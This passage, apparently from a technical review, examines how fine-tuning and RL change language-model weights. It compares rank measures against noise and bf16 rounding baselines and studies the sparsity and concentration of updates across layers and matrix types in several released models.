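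The other measures have baselines too. The participation ratio's baseline is about mn/(m + n), which averages 0.755 of full rank over this model's matrices. The measured value is 0.754. The baselines for the remaining measures follow from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the full range of singular values in a large random matrix. The next table applies these baselines to the earlier spectrum. Altaf reports the comparison as the gap to noise, which is 1 minus the ratio of the measured value to the baseline. The gap is zero for noise and approaches 100% for a very concentrated update.

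| Measure | One strong and 999 weak directions | Random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix | Gap to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (1%) | 1,000 | 987 | −1% |
| Effective rank | 986 | 805 | −22% |
| Energy rank (90%) | 891 | 510 | −75% |
| Participation ratio | 110 | 500 | 78% |
| Stable rank | 11 | 250 | 96% |

The example is far more concentrated than noise by the last two measures but less concentrated by the first three, because its 999 equal directions are more even than the spectrum of any random matrix. The baseline doesn't make the measures agree, but it shows which part of the spectrum each result comes from. Fine-tuning updates have less even tails than this example, and for the SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B all five gaps were positive, from about 2% for the threshold count to 78% for the stable rank.

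Another way to measure rank is to count only the directions that are stronger than noise would produce. A random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with an energy of 1,099 has a largest singular value of about 2.1, and only one direction in the example exceeds that. Thibeault and colleagues list a related rule that estimates the noise level from the median singular value. In the example, this rule sets the cutoff near 2.9 and also counts one direction.

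Random noise is a weak baseline, so an update can differ greatly from it without being meaningful. The difference between the OLMo 2 base model and the SFT model that turned out to be unrelated to it had a stable rank of 0.077 of the maximum, almost the same as the 0.080 for the real SFT update, while noise gave 0.336. Altaf therefore adds stricter baselines, such as the pretrained weights and models fine-tuned on other kinds of text.

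### Directions that rounding could have produced

Bf16 rounding adds a small error to every stored weight, and these errors add a noise matrix to ΔW. To estimate the strength of this noise, Altaf simulates a random error of up to half a rounding step for each weight, separately for the two checkpoints. The largest singular value of the simulated error matrix is the rounding floor.

The reasoning depends on Weyl's inequality, which limits how far adding one matrix to another can move its singular values. If D is the true change and E the rounding error, then for every i

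|σᵢ(D + E) − σᵢ(D)| ≤ ‖E‖₂.

Suppose that the true change D has rank 100. Its 101st singular value is zero, so the 101st singular value of the stored update is at most the floor, ‖E‖₂. By the same reasoning, if 300 singular values of a stored update lie above the floor, the true change has rank at least 300.

For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with weights near 0.01, the rounding step is 0.000061, and the two rounding errors together have a typical size of 0.000025. This puts the floor at about 2 × √1,000 × 0.000025, or 0.0016. The whole error matrix is about 0.25% of the size of the weights. The OLMo DPO and RL updates are 0.4% and 0.3%, so rounding error could make up much of both. Only 3% of the directions in the RL update are above the floor.

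Rounding error inflates some measures much more than others. When simulated rounding error is added to a rank-one change ten times as strong as the floor, the threshold count at 1% rises to about 870 out of 1,000, while the stable rank rises only to about 3.5.

The simulation probably overstates the error for small updates. If a weight barely moves, both checkpoints round it to the same value and the two errors cancel, as Altaf acknowledges. If training started from the stored bf16 file, the starting weights have no rounding error relative to that run, so only the final rounding matters, which would lower the floor by about 30%.

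A direction whose singular value is below the noise floor can still be real, but the singular value alone does not prove it. According to Thibeault and colleagues, if the singular values of the noise range from 0 to 2, an added direction is visible above them only if its strength exceeds 1. A direction of strength 1.5 produces a singular value of about 2.17, while one of strength 0.9 produces none above the noise.

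### Measuring W instead of ΔW

Some studies compare the full weight matrices before and after training, W₀ and W₁, instead of computing the rank of ΔW. One measure is the change in effective rank from W₀ to W₁. Zhu and colleagues use two others, spectral drift and principal angles.

Spectral drift compares the two lists of singular values:

drift = ‖σ(W₁) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖.

Weyl's inequality also applies here, with ΔW as the error, so no singular value of W can change by more than ‖ΔW‖₂. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random weights with a typical size of 0.01 has a largest singular value of about 0.63. A random update 1% as large has a spectral norm of about 0.0063, so it can change the largest singular value of W by at most 1%. A more concentrated update with the same Frobenius norm but a stable rank of 11 would have a spectral norm of 0.03, which raises the limit to about 5%.

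Zhu and colleagues also give a bound on all the shifts together. The sum of their squares cannot exceed the energy of ΔW. Dividing by the energy of W₀ and taking the square root shows that the drift cannot exceed the relative size of the update, ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W₀‖_F. An update of 0.3% therefore cannot cause a drift above 0.3%, whatever its rank. Zhu and colleagues found much less drift after RL than after SFT, but smaller updates alone would produce some of that difference.

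Singular values also contain no information about direction. Reversing the order of the rows of W would ruin the model, but the drift would be zero. The effective rank would also stay the same, since Roy and Vetterli prove that rotating a matrix does not change it. Principal angles measure changes in direction. Let the columns of U₀ be the k strongest output directions of W₀, and the columns of U₁ those of W₁. The singular values of U₀ᵀU₁ are the cosines of the principal angles between the spaces spanned by the two sets. A cosine of 1 means that a direction is still within the original space, and 0 means that it is perpendicular to that space. The same calculation works for the input directions.

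The size of the update limits the angles too, but the limit depends on how well separated the singular values are:

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ(W₀) − σₖ₊₁(W₁)).

Zhu and colleagues take both singular values in the denominator from W₀. This makes the bound slightly too strict, though the two versions are nearly equal when the update is small compared with the gap. For an update with a spectral norm of 0.0063, the largest possible angle is under 4 degrees if the gap is 0.1 and about 39 degrees if it is 0.01. A large angle may therefore mean only that a tiny update mixed two directions with almost equal singular values, and the result can depend heavily on the choice of k.

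Weyl's inequality is not enough to tell whether an update will change the effective rank of W much. The smallest singular values in the random example are around 0.0003, so a shift of 0.0063 could multiply them many times over. Altaf tested this by adding to W a random matrix with the same energy as the real update. In seven pairs of base and instruct models, neither the real nor the random updates changed the effective rank of W by more than 0.5%, so a nearly constant effective rank cannot by itself show that post-training is superficial.

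## Are fine-tuning updates low-rank or full-rank?

The idea that fine-tuning makes a low-rank change came from work on how few parameters a developer needs to train. *HYPERADAPT* (Gurung and Campbell, 2025) traces it to the intrinsic dimension hypothesis, which holds that a model can usually learn a task by changing its weights only within a low-dimensional subspace. LoRA applied the same idea to individual weight matrices in 2021.

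Measurements of full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, seemed to show that updates are high-rank instead. Altaf reports that Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that capturing 90% of the energy in these updates takes 10 to 100 times the typical LoRA rank. Mukherjee and colleagues later reported average ranks of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum for four models trained with DPO, KTO, PRIME and GRPO.

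These results are compatible. LoRA's success shows that some low-rank update is good enough for many tasks. The later measurements describe the updates that training produces when nothing limits their rank. Many different updates can give a model much the same behaviour, and nothing in particular pushes ordinary training towards the one with the lowest rank.

Intrinsic dimension isn't a measure of matrix rank either, because an update can have high rank even when training adjusts few independent quantities. If R is a fixed random matrix and training adjusts only a single number c, the update cR lies in a one-dimensional subspace but has full rank, because R does. Gurung and Campbell's HyperAdapt is a practical example. It multiplies each row and each column of an n × m weight matrix by a trainable factor, so it trains only n + m numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting updates had close to full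 rank in most matrices, counting singular values of at least 0.01. After training on 1,000 worked solutions, the model solved 89.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Rank-one LoRA, with the same number of trainable parameters, reached 75.7%, and ordinary LoRA, with over 30 times as many, reached 88.8%. On harder problems, the three scores were much closer, at 64.0%, 62.6% and 63.6% respectively.

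### Why sparse updates have full rank by chance

Changing a small, random subset of weights would produce an update of nearly full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues, however, treat the combination of sparsity and full rank as a finding about RL. In their interpretation, training selects a small subset of weights that can still span almost the whole space.

A square matrix has full rank if its determinant isn't zero. The determinant is a sum of products, each with one entry from every row and every column. If at least one of these products is nonzero, the determinant can be zero only if the products cancel exactly, which almost never happens when the entries have unrelated values. So in practice, the matrix loses rank only if every product contains a zero. When this happens in a large matrix with randomly placed zeros, it is almost always because a whole row or column is zero.

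If training changes a random 5% of the weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each row has about 205 changed entries, and the chance that a given row has none is 0.95⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10⁻⁹¹. Empty rows become likely only when the share of changed weights falls to about 0.2%. Mukherjee and colleagues report a range of 5–30% for RL, where even randomly placed changes would be expected to produce a full-rank update. But if plain SGD changes only 0.01% of the weights at random, about two thirds of the rows are empty, so the rank can be at most about a third of the maximum.

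Real changes aren't placed completely at random, so a few rows might be nearly empty, which could explain why the reported ranks fall slightly short of 100%. Another possible explanation is the cutoff below which singular values count as zero, which is unstated. A common software default for 32-bit numbers would be about 0.0005 of the largest singular value for a matrix of this size. In a square random matrix, about 0.06% of the singular values fall below that. If one direction is ten times as strong as the strongest in the noise, the cutoff rises tenfold and about 0.6% fall below it, so the measured rank is 99.4% even though the weak directions haven't changed.

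Rounding can also turn a low-rank change into a sparse, full-rank one. Suppose training adds exactly 0.00002 to every weight of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, which is a rank-one change. The original weights are bf16 numbers that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. After the result is rounded back to bf16, a weight changes only if the addition exceeds half a rounding step, which happens for weights smaller than about 0.0078 in magnitude. About 30% of the weights change. Their positions depend on where the original matrix happened to have small weights, so the stored update almost certainly has rank 1,000. Its stable rank is only about 3.5, because the changes all have the same sign.

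"Sparse but full-rank" therefore fits a run that needed thousands of directions, but it also fits a run that needed only one.

### Matched fine-tunes of two small models

Altaf compared each rank measure with its noise baseline, using updates from training runs that differed mainly in their data. The runs fine-tuned all the attention and feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, another small open model. One run on each model used 10,000 instructions with example answers. Other runs used Wikipedia articles, Python code, or the same Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. All runs had the same optimiser settings and nearly the same number of training tokens, about 1.7 to 1.9 million in each of three passes. The weights stayed in 32-bit precision, so rounding didn't erase the small changes.

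The table gives each measure as a share of full rank, averaged over the matrices.

| Model and matrix | Threshold count (1%) | Energy rank (90%) | Stable rank | Energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instructions | 0.973 | 0.541 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Qwen, Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.531 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Qwen, code | 0.975 | 0.543 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Qwen, shuffled words | 0.941 | 0.440 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
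| Qwen, original weights | 0.976 | 0.590 | 0.178 | 2.2% |
| Qwen, noise | 0.996 | 0.716 | 0.436 | 0.6% |
| SmolLM2, instructions | 0.951 | 0.439 | 0.025 | 8.3% |
| SmolLM2, Wikipedia | 0.948 | 0.425 | 0.020 | 9.6% |
| SmolLM2, code | 0.963 | 0.432 | 0.034 | 5.5% |
| SmolLM2, shuffled words | 0.863 | 0.275 | 0.009 | 21.0% |
| SmolLM2, original weights | 0.982 | 0.562 | 0.140 | 1.6% |
| SmolLM2, noise | 0.996 | 0.659 | 0.354 | 0.5% |

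Excluding the shuffled words but including a DPO run on Qwen, the updates' threshold count is only 2–5% lower than that of noise, while their stable rank is 78–94% lower. The updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The tail is substantial, because the strongest direction in the SmolLM2 instruction update holds less than 10% of the energy. Keeping 90% of that update's energy would require 44% of its directions, far more than a typical LoRA adapter has.

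The original weights also have a few strong directions, but the updates are more concentrated. In the three ordinary runs on each model, the updates' stable rank is 46–48% lower than the original weights' for Qwen and 75–86% lower for SmolLM2. The threshold count shows almost none of this difference.

Fine-tuning on instruction data doesn't give an unusually high or low stable rank. On Qwen, the stable ranks of the instruction, Wikipedia and code updates differ by less than 0.005, and on SmolLM2 the instruction update falls between the other two. Repeating these runs with a new random seed and a new sample of data changed the stable rank by at most 0.0014 on Qwen and 0.0003 on SmolLM2. The differences between datasets on SmolLM2 are much larger than that, so they probably reflect the data or the length of the run.

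Training longer on the same kind of data spread the weight update over more directions. The code files were long, so with the number of tokens fixed, the code runs took only about 700 training steps, compared with about 1,850 for the instruction runs. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, using more than twice as many tokens, the stable rank rose from 0.094 to 0.114 on Qwen and from 0.034 to 0.042 on SmolLM2.

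The shuffled text gave the most concentrated updates on both models, although a model can learn little from it beyond how often each word occurs. A top direction that simply makes common words more likely wouldn't explain the difference, because Altaf found that the top directions of the instruction and code updates also line up with word frequency in the later layers. The result remains unexplained, and Altaf didn't repeat the shuffled runs with a second seed. But it is a good reason not to take a low stable rank as a sign that a model has learned something simple and well defined.

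Two updates can have the same stable rank and still point in different directions. Altaf therefore compared the 16 strongest output directions of each pair of updates. A score of 1 means that they span the same space, and random directions score 0.02 to 0.04. Runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.32 on Qwen and 0.34 to 0.51 on SmolLM2, while runs on different data scored 0.20 to 0.22 on Qwen and 0.12 to 0.13 on SmolLM2. The data influenced the directions of the update more than how concentrated it was.

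This is the most careful comparison of rank measures so far, but it comes from a single researcher and uses models that are tiny by current standards. It also includes no RL run, and the only RL update Altaf measured comes from a released model.

### Thirteen released pairs

Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released checkpoints with up to eight billion weights. The threshold count was 91–99% of full rank in every pair, and the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. Removing the strongest direction from each update made little difference, so the low stable ranks don't come from one outlier. Each update had tens to hundreds of directions stronger than any in a random matrix of the same size.

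The table shows seven of the pairs. The last column gives the share of directions above the rounding floor.

| Update | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Directions above rounding floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 0.990 | 0.280 | 0.434 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 0.969 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 0.980 | 0.082 | 0.373 | 97% |
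| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from its base | 0.990 | 0.200 | 0.432 | 100% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT stage | 0.939 | 0.080 | 0.336 | Not measured |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.908 | 0.012 | 0.336 | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL stage | 0.922 | 0.013 | 0.336 | 3% |

The two Qwen2.5 instruct models differ more than fivefold in stable rank, even though they went through the same kind of post-training. The stable rank measured on one model therefore does not reliably predict the stable rank of another.

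Counting directions can be misleading, as in the OLMo RL stage. The smaller side of every matrix in this model is 2,048, so the threshold count corresponds to about 1,890 directions, but only about 60 of them are stronger than rounding alone could have made them. The others may include real changes, but we can't tell from the stored weights which ones came from training. The very low stable ranks are uncertain for the same reason. Altaf interprets them as a few real directions on top of rounding error and draws no conclusion from them about preference training or RL.

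The same caution applies to the ranks above 99% that Mukherjee and colleagues reported. Three of the four models with those ranks also appear in their tolerance comparison, where 68–76% of weights were unchanged even at the strictest tolerance, compared with 52% in the OLMo RL stage. Rounding probably affected those updates at least as much as it affected OLMo's. Repeating the measurement on 32-bit master weights would show how many of the directions remain without that rounding.

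### Updates that really are low-rank

Some full fine-tuning produces low-rank updates even when nothing limits their rank. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a 31-million-weight model on artificial facts, each linking a subject to an object through one of six relationships. They then fine-tuned it to change one fact, change ten facts, or give the same answer to every question about one relationship. They measured rank as the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the update.

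Changing a single fact produced an update with a rank under 40, out of a possible 256. If "captured" refers to energy, a random 256 × 256 matrix would need about 156 directions, far more than this update. Larger edits gave much higher ranks, even when all ten facts received the same new answer.

The rank of an update probably depends on the amount and variety of the training data. If x is a weight matrix's input for one token, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, then the gradient for that token is δxᵀ, which has rank one. The rank of a sum of these gradients can't exceed the number of tokens. Training repeatedly on one fact adds many nearly identical gradients, so a few directions should dominate the update. With millions of varied tokens, the bound is too high to restrict the rank. Adam also rescales each weight's update separately, which can raise the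 rank further.

However, the model also trained on more data for the larger edits. The training set for ten edits was ten single-edit sets joined together, so it was ten times as large. Altaf's longer code runs suggest that the extra training alone would spread an update out.

*Behemoth* also shows that the rank of an unconstrained update is a poor guide to the rank a task needs. Ten identical edits gave a high-rank update under full fine-tuning, but a rank-32 LoRA adapter made the same edits. Ten different edits needed a LoRA rank of at least 64. When the researchers trained fewer layers for the larger edits, the rank of the update fell, in some cases by a factor of ten, and the edits could still succeed. Iofinova and Alistarh conclude that the measured rank doesn't help in choosing a rank for LoRA.

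*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a second example, from robotics. It found low-rank RL updates in one small component of robot-control models, the "timestep modules". These updates had an effective rank of only 6 to 30, compared with 250 to 650 when the model learned by imitating demonstrations. Effective rank gives a lot of weight to weak directions, so a value this small can't come from a few strong directions plus a long tail of weak ones. But the attention and feed-forward updates in the same models remained high-rank, and RL-trained image and video generators did not show the low-rank timestep pattern.

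### Does one direction dominate RL updates?

Several papers report that a single direction dominates RL updates to language models, which seems incompatible with the updates being nearly full-rank. In the best known of these, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest singular direction of each ΔW and added it to the original model. On average, the resulting model had 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy.

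This measures behaviour rather than rank. Cai and colleagues also scaled up the strongest direction until its norm (the square root of its energy) matched that of the whole update. The table gives their figures for five kinds of training. Squaring the share of the norm gives the approximate share of the energy. Distillation here means training on another model's answers or, in the online version, on the model's own answers with guidance from another model. DAPO is an RL method related to GRPO.

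| Training | Top direction's share of the norm | Approximate share of the energy | Accuracy with the enlarged top direction, relative to full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.7% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Online distillation | 10.5% | 1.1% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 1.3% | 62.3% |
| Offline distillation | 12.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| RL (DAPO) | 19.3% | 3.7% | 100% |

The RL update is the most concentrated of the five, with 3.7% of its energy in the top direction, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 27. Noise would put only 0.06% to 0.22% there in matrices with the shapes found in Qwen3-8B. But more than 96% of the update's energy is in other directions, and the researchers had to strengthen the top direction about fivefold to match the whole update.

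How concentrated an update is doesn't predict the accuracy figures very well. Offline distillation has a more concentrated update than DPO, but its top direction recovers almost nothing. The size of the updates may matter more. Cai and colleagues give an average norm of 10.75 for SFT, 21.24 for offline distillation and 0.01 for RL. They describe the gap as one to two orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of at least 1,000. If these are averages per matrix, the SFT test puts a norm of 10.75 into one direction. The largest singular value of a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with weights of typical size 0.02 is only about 2.6, so a change that large could easily break the model.

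The SFT accuracy suggests that it did. The same base model scored 62% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after only 5% of its RL training, so a result near zero is almost certainly worse than no update at all. An RL update a thousand times smaller couldn't do as much damage. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of low rank from that of small size.

The 99% figure is a ratio of final accuracies, so it also counts what the original model could already do. If training raised accuracy from 62% to 81%, a model that scored 80.3% would have 99% of the final accuracy but about 96% of the improvement, which is still a lot for one direction per matrix.

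Later papers use "dominance" for other quantities. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) measures the share of energy and reports typical values of about 18% for a Qwen model, 13% for a Llama model and 9% for a Mistral model. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) divides the largest singular value by the sum of all singular values and calls the result an energy ratio, although it doesn't square the values. That share rose early in RL training and was higher with LoRA. LoRA's rank limit partly explains the higher share, since an adapter of rank 8 has at most eight nonzero singular values and the largest must be at least an eighth of their sum.

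These definitions give very different numbers for the same matrix. In the earlier example with one direction of strength 10 and 999 of strength 1, the top direction has 30% of the norm, 9% of the energy and 1% of the summed singular values.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives a description close to Altaf's. It found one large singular value in RL updates, followed by a quick drop and then a long, almost straight decline. The top direction didn't hold most of the energy, and the effective rank remained substantial.

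Ye and colleagues' interpretation of the tail is less convincing. They argue that such a regular decline must come from training rather than random noise, but the singular values of a square random matrix, sorted by size, also drop quickly at first and then fall in nearly a straight line. They also derive the rank-one gradient for a single token and take it as support for one dominant direction. The derivation is correct, but it also applies to SFT, and an average of rank-one matrices can have any rank. One direction dominates only if the gradients for different tokens point in similar directions.

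### The strongest directions of the original weights

An update can be concentrated without affecting the strongest directions of the matrix it changes. Zhu and colleagues measured how much training changed the singular values of W (spectral drift) and rotated its strongest directions (principal angles). They examined Qwen3-8B after SFT and then RL, a 1.5-billion-weight model after a long RL run, and two versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained with SFT and one with RL. RL barely rotated the strongest directions and left the singular values almost identical, while SFT changed both much more. Models trained with RL to use tools, and others trained with DPO or SimPO, also showed little change.

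Much of this contrast follows from the size of the updates, which limits how much drift they can cause. The share of unchanged weights gives a rough estimate of that size. In the 8-billion-weight model, 0.6% of weights were unchanged after SFT and 69.5% after RL, which implies updates of about 30% and 0.15% of the weights' size. The RL update was too small to change the singular values visibly, whatever its direction. The two 14-billion-weight models are closer, at about 0.9% and 0.15%, but the SFT update still allowed about six times as much drift. A fairer test would shrink the SFT update to the size of the RL update before measuring either quantity.

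Altaf also controlled for size by comparing the real updates with random updates of the same size. Neither kind changed the effective rank of W much, but the real updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times less. Post-training therefore preserved the effective rank better than random updates did, but this was true of ordinary instruct models, so it isn't evidence of a special property of RL.

Another approach is to measure the share of the update's energy that lies in W's leading directions, which doesn't depend on the update's size. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports that a block built from W's strongest directions captured 7.0% of the energy of an RL update, while an equally large block built from the update's own strongest directions captured 63.8%. A random update could produce a similar gap. If the block covered 26% of the input and output directions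 of a square matrix, a random update would have about 7% of its energy in W's block and 64% in its own. The share in W's block would be evidence that RL avoids the leading directions only if it were clearly below the level expected by chance for a block of that size.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the idea by training with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the strongest directions of W and so pushes the update towards them. In RL runs with ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates, PiSSA had no clear advantage over standard LoRA, and it often collapsed earlier at higher learning rates. This fits their view that RL works better away from those directions, but the same learning rate may have a larger effect on the model when training acts on them.

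## Which layers and matrices change?

A sparsity or rank figure for a whole model can hide large differences between its matrices. How much it hides depends on whether researchers count every weight or every matrix equally.

### Counting weights or counting matrices

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, each key matrix has 114,688 weights (128 × 896). Each gate matrix has about 4.36 million (4,864 × 896), 38 times as many. The table shows the combined sparsity of one key matrix and one gate matrix in two hypothetical cases.

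| | Key 50% unchanged, gate 90% | Key 90% unchanged, gate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight counts equally | 89% | 51% |
| Every matrix counts equally | 70% | 70% |

The key matrix has little effect on sparsity when the weights are pooled. Averaging the sparsity of the matrices gives 70% in both cases, although training changed 11% of the weights in one case and 49% in the other. In this model, the three feed-forward matrices hold 88% of the weights in a layer's seven matrices, so a pooled figure mostly describes them.

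Including the embeddings can also change the measured sparsity. They hold about 136 million of this model's 494 million weights. If training left 80% of the layers' weights and 99% of the embedding weights unchanged, the sparsity would be 80% without the embeddings and 85% with them.

Many papers use more than one kind of average. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate sparsity over all weights together but average the rank over matrices. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. It also calculates sparsity over all weights together, but reports the median stable rank across matrices.

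The mean and median stable rank of an update can differ considerably. For Altaf's instruction update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the mean is 0.097 of the maximum, but the median of the seven matrix types is 0.064. The value matrices raise the mean because they contribute 37% of the total, though they hold less than 1% of the weights.

### Sparsity by layer and matrix type

Mukherjee and colleagues plotted the update sparsity of every layer and matrix type for one model trained with DPO and one trained with PRIME. Nearly all had similar sparsity, but the normalisation weights hardly changed in either model.

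Other measurements also show that the changes are spread widely. *PRISM* (2026) examined RL in a model that combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing tokens directly. After RL, 93.5% of the attention weights, 94.5% of the feed-forward weights and 93.9% of the Mamba weights had changed by less than 1%. Yu and colleagues found no matrix type that dominated in every layer after on-policy distillation.

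One can estimate the sparsity of each matrix, which Zhu and colleagues do not list, from the chance levels they give for the overlap between runs. In the 13th layer of five RL-trained models, these levels imply that about 54% of the output matrix, 64% of the value matrix, and 58–62% of each of the others changed.

Adam and rounding could produce this evenness even if RL has no deeper tendency to affect all matrices alike. Adam changes weights by similar amounts throughout the model, so rounding should erase similar shares of the changes in matrices whose weights are similar in size.

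Fine-tuning changes the embeddings and output head, which are outside the layers, differently from the layers themselves. In the 7-billion-weight models that *Sparsity Curse* compared, RL rarely changed either part. SFT also rarely changed the embeddings, but it changed the output head substantially. A comparison between RL and SFT can therefore depend on whether it includes these parts.

### Why normalisation weights hardly change

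Normalisation weights are often near 1, while most other weights are around 0.01. Rounding could therefore explain why normalisation weights so rarely change.

A bf16 weight of exactly 1 has to fall by about 0.002 or rise by about 0.004 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, which Mukherjee and colleagues used in their own DPO and PRIME experiments, the fall takes about 3,900 steps and the rise about 7,800, with every step in the same direction. A weight of 0.01 takes only about 62 steps to change. Few RL runs are long enough to change many weights near 1.

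In training without master weights, a weight's size can determine whether it changes. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) found that no weight larger than 0.003 changed in a 40-step check on Qwen2.5-0.5B at a learning rate of 0.000005. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) calculates that an update of 0.00001 cannot change any bf16 weight above about 0.004. With master weights, small updates can add up, so the size limit is less strict.

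Neither study tested normalisation weights separately, so the rounding explanation remains an inference. *Sparsity Curse* found that SFT almost never changed these weights either, which is hard to explain by rounding because, at a common SFT learning rate of 0.00002, about 100 downward steps would be enough to change them. Perhaps the gradients for these weights often change sign or are weak for some other reason.

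Checking the 32-bit master weights would help show whether normalisation weights change. *SparseRL-Sync* found that more than 99% of all master weights changed at each update, but normalisation weights make up less than 0.001% of that model, so this could be true even if none of them changed.

### Tensors with no visible change

*SparseRL-Sync* also counted the tensors (separately stored matrices or vectors of weights) in which no bf16 value changed. The model was a 30-billion-weight Qwen mixture of experts, whose feed-forward blocks contain many small networks called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them. One might expect experts that receive few tokens to stay unchanged.

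Over ten consecutive updates, 3,010 of the tracked expert tensors (98%) changed every time, and only 14 (0.46%) never changed. Skipping unchanged tensors would therefore save very little bandwidth.

The count is a poor measure of how much each expert changed, though. A tensor counts as changed if a single value differs, and each expert tensor here has more than a million values. Adam's running average of past gradients can also keep changing an expert's weights after the expert stops receiving tokens.

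About 5–6% of all tensors had no visible change at a typical update. Most of these may hold normalisation weights. The percentages imply that the researchers tracked 3,072 expert tensors, which would cover a quarter of this model's experts if the software stored two tensors for each. With that many expert tensors, the model would have about 3,400 tensors in total, of which 193, or 5.7%, hold normalisation weights. The paper does not list the unchanged tensors, so the match between 5.7% and 5–6% could be a coincidence.

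### Stable rank by matrix type

Rank varies more between matrix types than sparsity does, partly because the noise baseline depends on a matrix's shape. The table compares Altaf's instruction updates with noise.

| Matrix | Qwen2.5-0.5B update | Noise | Update as share of noise | SmolLM2-360M update as share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.032 | 0.252 | 13% | 7% |
| Key | 0.064 | 0.536 | 12% | 11% |
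| Value | 0.251 | 0.535 | 47% | 8% |
| Output | 0.057 | 0.251 | 23% | 4% |
| Gate | 0.064 | 0.492 | 13% | 5% |
| Up | 0.072 | 0.492 | 15% | 5% |
| Down | 0.139 | 0.493 | 28% | 7% |

In Qwen, the query and key updates are about equally concentrated relative to noise of the same shape. The key update has twice the stable rank of the query update, but noise matrices of those two shapes differ by the same factor. The value update is less concentrated than the others relative to noise, with a stable rank nearly half that of noise of the same shape.

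That difference does not appear in SmolLM2, where the value update is about as concentrated as the rest. The original value matrices may partly explain this. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's value matrices had a stable rank of 0.453, which was 85% of the noise level and the highest of any matrix type in that model. But SmolLM2's value matrices were also the least concentrated in their model, so the original weights cannot be the whole explanation.

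Depth matters much less. When Altaf divided each network into quarters, the mean stable rank of the instruction update ranged from 0.091 to 0.103 in Qwen and from 0.021 to 0.029 in SmolLM2. It was slightly higher in the middle of both networks.

### Stripes inside the matrices

Similar sparsity across matrices does not mean that the changes are scattered evenly inside them. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL-trained models that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model. For each weight in the 13th layer, they calculated

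C = (number of runs that changed the weight) / 5.

Maps of C show stripes. In Q, K and V, some whole rows changed in most of the runs, while others changed much less often. In O, the stripes follow columns. RL-trained models from the Llama and Mistral families show similar stripes.

The orientation of the stripes matches the structure of attention. Each row of Q, K or V computes one number in the vector that an attention head uses, and each column of O multiplies one number from a head's result. The stripes therefore correspond to particular entries in the heads' vectors.

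In their own run on the same starting model, Zhu and colleagues measured the share of changed weights in each row of Q and each column of O after 240, 720 and 1,200 updates. The totals grew, but the peaks and troughs were already in place after 240 updates and stayed there. The columns of Q and the rows of O showed no clear pattern.

Some of this stability arises because each measurement compares the model with its starting point, so most weights that had changed by update 240 still count as changed at update 1,200. Counting only the weights that changed between two later checkpoints would be a stricter test.

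*SparseRL-Sync* examined individual updates in a different model and found that, by the tenth update, about three quarters of the positions that changed in a typical tensor had already changed in an earlier update. Each update changed about 0.6% of the weights, so if the positions were random, at most about 6% would be repeats. But a master weight that has just crossed a rounding boundary is still close to it and can easily cross back. This would produce many repeats even if training had no lasting tendency to change those weights.

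Zhu and colleagues' masks may also include changes too small to alter a bf16 value. They report that 53.8% of the weights were unchanged in DeepScaleR, one of the five models. *Sparsity Curse* and Yu and colleagues found 77–78% for the same model, using bf16 values and the absolute tolerance of 0.00001. That tolerance hides changes only in weights below about 0.002, and Qwen models probably have too few of those to explain a gap of 24 points. If Zhu and colleagues read a 32-bit file without rounding it, their test, with its 0.1% tolerance, would have counted many changes that rounding to bf16 removes. Either way, their tolerance scales with a weight's size, so their test detects changes in small weights more easily.

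### Principal and low-magnitude weights

To describe which weights RL changes, Zhu and colleagues built two masks from the starting weights. The principal mask comes from earlier work on SFT. It rebuilds a matrix from only its k strongest directions,

W⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ,

and selects the positions where this reconstruction has its largest entries, up to a chosen share α of the matrix. A principal weight can itself be small, if the weaker directions cancel most of what the strong ones contribute. The low-magnitude mask ignores directions and selects the share α of weights closest to zero.

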